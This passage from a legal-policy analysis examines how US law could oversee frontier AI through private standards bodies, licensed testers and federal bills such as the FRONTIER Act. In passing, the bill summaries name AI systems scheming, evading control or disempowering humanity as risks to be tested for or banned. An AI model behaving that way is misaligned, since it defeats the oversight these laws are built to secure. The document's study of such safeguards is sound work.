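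Overseeing a private body takes agency staff, and officials who have to approve thousands of enforcement steps may start approving them automatically. *Consumers' Research* suggests that courts would tolerate automatic approval of recommendations, but the Supreme Court has not said whether it would accept it as readily for a search.

### Whether a private body is really private

Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas company, made a different argument in the Fifth Circuit. It said the authority's directors hold federal power and are therefore officers, whom only the president, a court or a department head can appoint. None of these had appointed the directors.

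The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim because it found that the horse-racing authority was private, so its directors could not be federal officers. The court applied *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was part of the government despite its corporate form. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to serve public goals, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The horse-racing authority had incorporated itself in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the act, and the government appoints none of its directors.

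The Cato Institute objects that this lets Congress avoid the Appointments Clause by handing government power to a company. It argues that judges should ask whether the directors hold significant federal authority, whatever the organization is called. The Justice Department took a similar view in its 2007 opinion on federal officers. Duncan answered that only the Supreme Court could replace *Lebron* with that test. He also thought the private nondelegation doctrine already prevents the worst abuses, because it requires a private body to remain subordinate to an agency.

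The objection has some merit, since a director's power over a trainer is the same wherever the organization was incorporated. But accepting it might not improve supervision. Congress could satisfy the Appointments Clause by having the FTC appoint the directors and still let them search barns without anyone's approval.

Drafters who give an agency more control over a private body's board help to show that the body is subordinate, but they also make it look more like part of the government. The accounting oversight board's statute calls it private, but the Supreme Court has treated it as governmental because Congress created it and the SEC appoints its members. Similarly, the FCC appoints the telecom company's board, yet the Court analyzed that company as a private adviser.

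A private body can also be challenged over its members' financial interests. The horse-racing plaintiffs cited *Carter Coal* to argue against letting people regulate their competitors, but both the trial court and the Fifth Circuit rejected the argument. The act restricts service by people with financial interests in the horses it covers, and the plaintiffs' only evidence of bias was the members' biographies. An industry body with weaker conflict-of-interest rules would be easier to challenge, even if an agency had full control of its decisions.

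### Standards that a law adopts in advance

A private standard can also become binding without its author enforcing anything. Building codes and product safety rules often require compliance with a document that a professional association wrote. If the law names a particular edition, this raises little constitutional difficulty, because officials could read the text before they adopted it. Under federal publication rules, a regulation's reference to an outside standard covers only the approved edition, and the agency has to act again to adopt a later one.

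A law that adopts a standard "as amended from time to time" is riskier, because the association could then change everyone's duties by a vote, without any official's agreement. Courts have been more willing to accept such laws when an agency reviews the result. In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), federal rules required states to have actuaries certify certain Medicaid payment rates under standards written by a private actuarial board. Those standards required the rates to cover a federal fee on insurers, which cost the states hundreds of millions of dollars. The Fifth Circuit upheld the arrangement because the health department had chosen to use the standards and kept the final decision on whether to approve a state's contracts.

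The Supreme Court declined to hear the states' appeal in 2022. Justice Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, agreed that the case was poorly suited for review but was troubled that a private group had in effect decided what the states must pay. The ruling they appealed still gives some support to updating standards automatically, but at least three justices may want a public official to be more closely involved in the updates.

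Congress could try to keep a private AI standard current by letting each new edition take effect after 60 days unless an agency objects. *Braidwood* treated the power to block a recommendation as adequate control over officers inside the government. But *Consumers' Research*, which involved a private body, emphasized that nothing could take effect without the agency's approval, and a court might not count silence as approval. It would be safer for the agency to adopt each edition in a short order, which would also identify the official who approved it.

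## Proposals for a private AI standards body

Four proposals in 2026 used FINRA as a model for regulating frontier AI. They came from Mark Thomas, then a Harvard Law School student; Google; Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind; and a group around Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Each would put a federal supervisor over a body that industry funds or helps to run. They differ most on who decides which AI models the body covers.

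*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, April 2026) proposes that Congress require every frontier developer to join one body with binding rules. A developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later and loses customers to faster rivals, and antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree to slow down together. Thomas argues that if the same rules bound every developer, none would lose customers by being careful. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological danger would have to submit further safety results before release. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company, and a federal agency could sue if the body did nothing.

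Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) followed in June and called the body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Developers would join once they had trained a model with 10^26 operations. Google considers that figure a poor measure of risk, so either the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the FARO would soon replace it with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

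Google proposes that, until common standards exist, outside auditors check once a year whether each developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer could respond to problems before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO. The white paper says developers "could be required" to pass tougher audits later, but Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

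Hassabis proposed a standards body in an essay published on July 14. Developers would submit models to it up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Taking part would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved itself. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, was disappointed that Hassabis had no plan for what to do with models the body found dangerous.

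Three days later, news broke of a plan, which Bessent had helped develop, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The regulator would let both Wall Street firms and AI companies help set safety standards. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, by Eastland and Cook, reported that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan but Trump had not yet reviewed it.

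### Where the White House plan stands

The administration has since settled for something weaker. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials circulated a draft executive order in August calling for a self-regulatory organization, but that work on it stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's later reporting, says the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported that Bessent told a House committee that large labs must not have "regulatory capture."

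On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to review the audits. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, but Trump called it "morally binding," according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

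At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because these standards are internal to each company, the Accord creates no common threshold and no body with the power to set one. A federal task force announced on October 4 has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its report is therefore due around the start of February.

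Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). SAFA would write standards for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and decide which models need evaluation. When the article was published, the planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, and they did not expect it to cover Meta or many open-source developers at first.

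SAFA would have no statutory authority, so compliance would be voluntary and the private nondelegation doctrine would not apply. The arrangement would be subject to antitrust law, however, because three rivals would be agreeing on how to release their products. *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) considers antitrust the main legal limit on industry self-regulation. Thomas suggests that the president could avoid this limit by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that is exempt from antitrust liability. The president could then refuse to buy from companies that ignore the resulting standards. A developer with few federal customers could still ignore the standards.

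### Thomas's design

Thomas set out the most detailed design in a second article, published a month after *Slaughter*. Congress would require any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations to join the body, and officials could add a company that had clearly arranged its business to stay below that threshold. Foreign firms would not join, but they would have to follow the rules without a vote. Companies that run models with published weights would answer directly to the government supervisor.

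The supervisor would set the coverage threshold, and the private body could only advise on it. Membership determines who pays compliance costs and votes on the rules, so existing members would want to set the threshold to suit themselves. Google's plan is weaker on this point because the FARO might write the test for its own membership.

Thomas would form the supervisor from the CAISI staff who test models before release, making them a separate regulator inside the Commerce Department. The staff who develop voluntary standards would stay in NIST. He thinks the SEC, which the Bessent plan reportedly names for that role, has unmatched experience supervising private regulators but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge cyber and biological threats.

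Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has a similar balance, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. In April Thomas wanted each developer to have its own seat, but he now wants the developers to elect their governors jointly. A new governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could dismiss them.

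The body's technical staff would draft rules with help from engineers on loan from developers, but no rule could take effect until the supervisor approved it. The supervisor could request a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's answer was inadequate. Thomas would limit this power to subjects listed in the statute and let courts review how the supervisor used it. In Thomas's April version, minor changes such as updates to testing benchmarks could take effect at once, and the agency could suspend them later. This would be legally risky for AI because a harder benchmark can determine whether a finished model may be sold.

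Enforcement would consist mostly of inspections. Staff would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Every model would have to pass safety tests before the developer deployed it, even for internal use. A developer could appeal a finding to the board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court. The private body would handle lighter sanctions such as extra testing, while the supervisor would concentrate on suspensions and large fines.

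This division of work mostly addresses the courts' concerns, but Thomas does not say whether a model that fails its tests stays off the market during an appeal. If it does, a developer could lose months of sales before any official reviewed the private body's decision. For much the same reason, the D.C. Circuit blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine.

Thomas estimates that good AI engineers would cost about $1 million a year each. The money would come from a charge on companies that provide computing power, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum for the charge as a percentage of spending on computation. The maximum also has a legal advantage, because the three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* wanted Congress to set a rate or a cap for any domestic tax.

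### Whether a private board restores independence

Thomas argues that no supervising agency can be independent after *Slaughter*, so independence must come from a private board whose members the president cannot fire. He is probably right that the president could not fire them. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in the horse-racing case, the governors would be private citizens as long as the government did not permanently control most of the appointments. The first board is more vulnerable, because Thomas would allow Congress to name its independent governors in the statute. If a court decided the body was part of the government, those appointments would be void, since Congress may not choose federal officers.

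But the governors' job security would do little to protect a limit once it existed. Suppose the body bans the release of any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test, the supervisor approves the rule, and a new president wants to remove it. He cannot dismiss the governors, but he can replace the head of the supervising agency with someone who will rewrite the rule. That person would have to give reasons and might lose in court, but the same is true when an ordinary agency repeals one of its own rules, so the private board adds hardly any protection. The president could also have the supervisor raise the coverage threshold until no developer belonged to the body.

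The board would offer more protection for the work that comes before a rule. A hostile president could have the supervisor reject a draft, but he could not stop the staff from writing it or keep replacing governors until the board changed its mind, as the health secretary can with the task force in *Braidwood*. The staff would go on testing models and finding violations. Thomas claims only "a measure of institutional independence" for his design, which is fair, although the board would have much less independence than the FTC had before June 2026. That independence could also shrink over time, because a supervisor could veto every new governor and leave seats empty as terms ran out.

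Drafters cannot easily give the board more power, because a private regulator must stay subordinate to a public agency. The supervising agency in Thomas's proposal could not remove the board's governors even for cause, whereas the SEC can remove FINRA's for cause. The agency has enough other powers that this omission probably would not make the arrangement unlawful, but a board that could also overrule the agency on rules would be unlawful.

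### The appointments objection

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, thinks a FINRA-like AI regulator would be unconstitutional because FINRA already is. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues on its behalf that people who examine companies, write regulations and enforce federal law wield executive power, so they must hold office under the Appointments Clause, and that nobody at FINRA does. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

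The courts have not accepted this claim so far. According to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, the Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim about the horse-racing authority, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broad challenge to FINRA.

If the Supreme Court agreed with Morgan, Congress could fix an AI body's appointments by having the president or the commerce secretary choose its governors. The governors would then be federal officers, and after *Slaughter* Congress probably could not protect policymaking governors from dismissal. The body would therefore lose the independence that made a private board attractive. A body that only tested models and recommended action would not face this problem.

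### Supervision and speed

The Cato Institute accepts that supervision can make a private regulator lawful, but warns that the necessary approvals and appeals bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. FINRA's history supports this warning. A 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and SEC Chairman William O. Douglas said the government should keep its shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. After private regulators left gaps, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975. Cato calls the result "federalization" because the SEC increasingly makes the decisions while the private body does the daily work.

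Thomas argues that Congress has repeatedly given private regulators high salaries, industry money and quick procedures but never gives them to ordinary agencies, though he concedes that in theory it could. His argument is good on hiring, since a civil servant will not earn $1 million, but weaker on speed. Thomas said in April that a full revision of a FINRA rule often takes a few months, and developers may release better models in that time.

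Cato would divide the job among several specialized private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might oversee a body for hacking risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services might oversee one for biological risks. The bodies would write and run tests. A federal agency would either decide whether to suspend a release or exclude a developer, or promptly review a body's decision to do so before it took effect. CAISI would set the minimum tests and define the capability thresholds that bring a model into the system.

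Leaving coercive powers with the government would avoid most of the trouble that the horse-racing authority ran into. CAISI's role needs more work, because a threshold that decides whom the law covers is binding, and CAISI has no power to set binding thresholds. Congress could solve this by having the commerce secretary adopt CAISI's figures. A harder problem is that one general-purpose model may need approval from several bodies, and some dangers, such as humans losing control of a model, don't clearly fall under any agency.

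### Industry money and capture

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many risky bonds got high ratings. Nguyen and colleagues fear the same conflict of interest in a standards body that AI developers pay for. They propose funding the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the industry and letting developers pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND, a research organization with experience of classified projects, would do the evaluations. Developers would have to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

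The comparison with rating agencies fits some designs better than others. A bond issuer could choose who rated it, so a strict agency risked losing business. Under Thomas's plan there is only one regulator, and compute providers could not refuse to pay a charge fixed by law. Some industry influence would remain, because Google and other large compute providers also build frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues also point to "composition drift," in which changing conflicts of interest among a board's public members pull it away from public priorities.

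A small membership makes capture more likely. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, but an AI body might begin with a handful, all rich and politically powerful. In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer supports a private body provided that members do not control the threshold and a federal supervisor reviews serious sanctions before they take effect. He would also have the system expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

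Thomas thinks a dozen developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, and in his July article he adds that each would want inspectors to examine its rivals closely. That rivalry helps less when all the members want the same thing, such as keeping out a cheap newcomer. Rivals have also cooperated under a private regulator before. In 1994 a scandal broke over Nasdaq dealers who kept their profit on each trade high by avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. The SEC responded by requiring seats for the public on the regulator's board.

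### Licensed testers

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed private testers that check developers against standards set by others. Soon after *Slaughter*, his *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* argued that AI governance combines the technical job of measuring danger with the political job of deciding what to do about it. Because no law can now keep the political job away from politicians, he would "insulate the facts instead." Congress or an agency would set the risk thresholds. Competing testers would measure models against them and report to CAISI, and a tester that lost its independence would lose its accreditation.

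Freedman says this removes the objection to private bodies exercising government power, because testers would only measure. That is true if a test result has no automatic effect, but not if developers need a tester's certificate to release a model.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes an incentive instead of a ban. Developers could choose to join a private body authorized by the government. If the body certified that they met a heightened standard of care, they would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for injury) when customers misused their models. Several bodies would compete. According to Thomas, the plan discourages lax ones through collective punishment, because every member loses its protection if one member's safety failure leads the government to decertify the body. Thomas doubts that this would work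 in a specialized body with few members, who would exert little pressure on one another.

Joining Ball's plan is voluntary for a developer, but a person hurt by its model has no say. A certificate could take away that person's right to sue, even though no official had approved that particular certificate. The private body issuing certificates would therefore have binding authority over people outside the industry, and Congress would be wise to let an agency review its decisions. The plan also cannot impose a safety limit by itself, because a developer willing to risk lawsuits can stay outside it and release what it likes.

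Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, wants private companies to invent and sell better ways of regulating AI, an approach she calls regulatory markets in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). In the version Thomas describes, a government expert group sets the outcomes developers must achieve and licenses auditors, who must approve a model before its developer can release it. Thomas objects that the group would have to run its own tests to know whether the auditors were right, which would repeat their work. It could repeat less by checking only a sample of models, but it would still need its own skilled staff.

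In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly had also proposed a national register of frontier models, with a coverage threshold just above OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose that threshold because the government knew almost nothing about larger models, and they did not estimate the size at which models become dangerous. Developers would disclose their training data, computation and test results to the government in confidence. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties.

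The government could halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration, so the register would do more than require reporting. An official with that power could impose safety limits one model at a time, much as Lutnick did with Fable 5. The statute would need to specify when the official may suspend a registration and how a developer can contest the suspension.

Plans with competing testers also share a problem with credit rating agencies, because a developer can hire whichever tester is likely to pass its model. Accreditation is supposed to prevent this, but whoever grants it then has great influence over the results.

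### When the government dislikes a finding

A reader commenting on Freedman's article asks what would make an administration honor a measurement it dislikes. This is a serious question for his plan, which centers on CAISI, because CAISI's leaders answer to the commerce secretary. A secretary could tell CAISI to withhold an unwelcome result, and CAISI had already stopped publishing its research by November. If CAISI also controlled accreditation, the secretary could have the tester's accreditation revoked.

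Freedman answers that Congress, the states and the public could all act on the same findings, so no single office could suppress them. For this to work, testers would need a legal right to publish without CAISI's permission. Even then, the government might classify the most alarming results about hacking or biological weapons.

A government can also act before the evidence is available, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed. Independent testers might have found out sooner whether other models shared Fable 5's weakness, but unless a statute required Lutnick to wait for their results, he could have acted without them.

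If Congress let a bad test result block a release, officials would have to supervise the testers, and Freedman doesn't want officials supervising findings of fact. Congress can therefore probably do no more than require the secretary to respond to the testers' findings in writing.

Choosing a test is also partly a policy decision. A model might be able to break into a hospital's network with guidance from a skilled person but fail when it works alone. Testers would report little danger if they measured only unaided attacks and a lot if they allowed human help, and both reports would be accurate. Whoever decides which test counts and what score is too high also decides how much risk patients will bear.

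Choosing which harms to test for is a similar decision that comes earlier. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* points out that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules. The FARO would concentrate on national security and public safety, and Google would leave jobs, privacy and child safety to other laws. This division may be sensible because those harms need different expertise, but Nguyen and colleagues expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear.

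They also think the science is too immature for confident certificates. Models outgrow benchmarks, testers don't report uncertainty, and a result can become outdated as soon as the developer changes the model. They would certify a developer's testing and monitoring processes rather than a single score. These are reasons for Congress to name the harms and for an accountable official to choose the test conditions and the pass mark after public comment. Private testers could then run the tests with much less supervision, because they would have fewer policy choices to make.

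| Design | Who sets the line | Who can block it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | The supervisor sets the coverage threshold; the private body proposes safety limits | The supervisor | The private body, but the supervisor can also act directly |
| Google | 10^26 operations at first, then a test by NIST or the FARO | The supervising agency | The FARO, using outside auditors |
| Hassabis | Probably the standards body, using technical benchmarks | The federal supervisor | Nobody at first; later, developers must take part before a US release |
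| Bessent plan | Not public | Probably the SEC | Not public |
| SAFA | SAFA | No public official | Nobody, unless developers choose to comply |
| Cato Institute | CAISI | The commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI | Federal agencies |
| Freedman | Congress, or an agency by regulation | Congress, or the president if an agency sets it | The government |
| Ball | Each private body, for developers that join | The government, by withdrawing the body's authorization | The private body, by withholding the certificate that limits liability |
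| Hadfield's regulatory markets | A government expert group | The government | Licensed auditors, by refusing approval |

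## Government bodies in federal bills and state laws

Congress could also give the work to an ordinary government office. The leading federal bill on frontier AI relies on private testers, but a Commerce Department official would license them, and the commerce secretary would decide whether to stop a model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on July 23. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report when it released a new one. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned over $50 million in the past three years would also have to write a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. Those that had spent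 at least $10 billion and earned over $5 billion would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would do most of the government's work. This official would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, license the IVOs, receive reports of safety incidents, and decide whether to raise the coverage threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls this rulemaking power "narrow."

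The bill sets no general safety limit. Developers would choose their own risk thresholds for deciding whether to release a model. The under secretary might try to impose a common limit by requiring every framework to forbid the release of any model that can carry out a major cyberattack on its own. But courts want clear authorization for a power that large, and they might not find it in a clause about a framework's minimum contents.

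The IVOs would have a harder job than measuring, because the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this standard, a private tester would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. Freedman's argument for licensed testers depended on officials making such judgments.

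But an IVO's opinion would have limited legal force. A developer would have to describe what it was doing about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would say whether that was enough. The bill sets no fine for an unfavorable opinion, although the under secretary could write rules on when a developer must act on one. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

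### The secretary's emergency orders

Only the secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model, including its training or its use inside the company. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need the under secretary's agreement.

An order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk," defined as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Because Congress would specify both the harms and the power to stop a model, such an order should survive the objections that defeated broad actions under older statutes.

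The procedure would work as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the secretary decides there is no time, the order can come first.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.
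4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Courts could review a provisional order by itself only if the developer raised a constitutional claim. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales before any judge examined the evidence. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so under this procedure it would have ended before Anthropic could argue in court that the facts did not justify it.

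Anthropic would still have been better off in some respects. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. The public might have learned less than Congress, because the secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones.

The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the Fable 5 letter, but it might not have prevented the letter, because Lutnick's stated reason was possible use by foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could cite the same reason and export law again, and the developer would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

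### Whether the under secretary's appointment is valid

The secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote. Because the under secretary would hold a continuing post and write binding rules, the appointment would be constitutional only if the secretary had enough control for the under secretary to count as an inferior officer.

The secretary could dismiss the under secretary, because the bill includes no protection from removal. The secretary's power to review the under secretary's decisions is less clear. The bill gives the secretary final authority over emergency orders but doesn't mention review of regulations or licenses. A court would probably find that the secretary can review those too, because the under secretary is an official in the secretary's own department and the Supreme Court, in *Braidwood*, found a power of review in general statutes about the health department.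 A challenger would argue that because the bill mentions only emergency orders, Congress must have meant to leave regulations and licenses to the under secretary.

The secretary would have time to intervene in threshold changes, which could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication, although withdrawing a published rule usually requires another round of public comment. Licensing decisions have no such waiting period. The appointment is probably valid, but Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence that lets the secretary review everything the under secretary does.

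The bill also has a drafting problem. The Constitution refers to offices "established by Law," but the bill has no section establishing this one and mentions its creation only in the list of definitions. The only money it authorizes for the office is fees to cover the cost of registering developers. A court would probably accept the definition as enough, because the rest of the bill makes no sense without the office.

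Senate confirmation would avoid the inferior-officer question. The Senate already confirms the department's other under secretaries, and it could reject a nominee who knew nothing about AI. Confirmation would not make the office independent, since the president could still dismiss the under secretary.

### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise, but not lower, the threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue and spending thresholds. The under secretary must review all of these thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others.

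The under secretary could therefore raise the threshold to exempt harmless products as computation got cheaper, but could not lower it to cover dangerous models that better methods had made possible with less computation. The bill requires the under secretary to consider efficiency gains, even though such gains are a reason to lower the threshold. If the right figure fell below 10^26, the under secretary could only report this and wait for Congress to change the threshold. The under secretary also could not switch to a capability threshold.

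An increase might also be hard to undo. Suppose an under secretary raises the threshold to 10^27 in 2028, and a successor decides in 2030 that this was a mistake. The successor could argue that repealing the 2028 regulation merely restores the 10^26 threshold Congress chose. A developer would answer that the bill authorizes only increases, and that the repeal would be a decrease. The successor's reading seems better, because agencies can ordinarily repeal their own rules, but a court would decide without deferring to the under secretary.

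The limit on lowering the threshold protects small developers from an ambitious regulator. It also means that a secretary could weaken the law by regulation but would need a new statute to strengthen it. A secretary who raised the threshold to 10^28 would have to justify the change under the bill's criteria, but people who wanted stricter rules would find it hard to show the concrete injury they need to sue.

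### The earlier draft and CAISI

The bill grew out of the *Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The draft would have written CAISI into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would also have had CAISI license the IVOs. The secretary would have appointed CAISI's director, so CAISI would have been no more independent than the under secretary.

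Under the draft, CAISI would have been better equipped than the new office proposed in the FRONTIER Act. CAISI already tests models, and the draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and pay above the usual civil service scale for technical experts. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI or authorize that funding or higher pay. The new office would have to hire staff while writing its main regulations within 180 days.

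*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's sponsors split it into separate bills because it ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees. One of these efforts could leave Commerce with two AI bodies, because a June amendment to H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, under a different under secretary. If both bills passed as written, the official who licenses testers would have no duty to consult the center that tests models.

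### Three rival bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge. It also covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Within 90 days the department would have to start testing for dangers such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior," according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, potentially including model weights and training data. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

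The bill would require developers to have their systems tested, but a developer that cooperated could release a system even if it did badly. Each year the department would recommend to Congress a plan for federal oversight. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls this a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be sure to grow into active regulation. It might, but a later Congress would have to pass the limits, so this bill delegates less of the decision than the others do.

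A bill announced in September by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would have Congress itself impose the most important limit, a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. The first matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

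A ban that Congress writes into the statute raises few delegation problems, because no agency has to decide whether superintelligence should be legal. But someone still has to decide which models the ban covers. A developer could argue that a system with superhuman mathematics but poor judgment doesn't match humans broadly enough, and a prosecutor could argue that it does. Violations would carry up to 20 years in prison (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), and due process requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. The ban would be easier to defend in court if Congress let an agency define the listed traits by regulation, but that would delegate part of the decision to the agency.

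The bill would also pause development of systems above 10^25 operations until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a process for reviewing models. The president would nominate the department's head and could dismiss them at will. The pause is an unusually strict default because it would continue if the president refused to staff the department. But a president who wanted to end the pause could quickly set up a lenient department, so the statute would need to define an adequate review.

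The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

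The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would conflict. A section of the FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the exclusive federal response to imminent catastrophic risk, and no other law would authorize a response unless it "expressly refers" to that section. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act was unenforceable.

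| Bill | Who decides which models it covers | Who can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Congress; the under secretary can raise the threshold | The commerce secretary | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (S. 2938) | Congress | The bill itself, if the developer refuses testing | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
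| Sanders–Casar (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Congress | The bill itself, through its ban and pause | In committee in both chambers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Congress | The Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee |

All four bills will die when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. A bill passed next year would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

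### Why states can protect their officials

States don't face the constitutional problem that *Slaughter* created for Congress, because Article II doesn't cover how a state arranges its government. In *Dreyer v. Illinois* (1902), the Supreme Court said that each state decides for itself how far to separate legislative, executive and judicial power.

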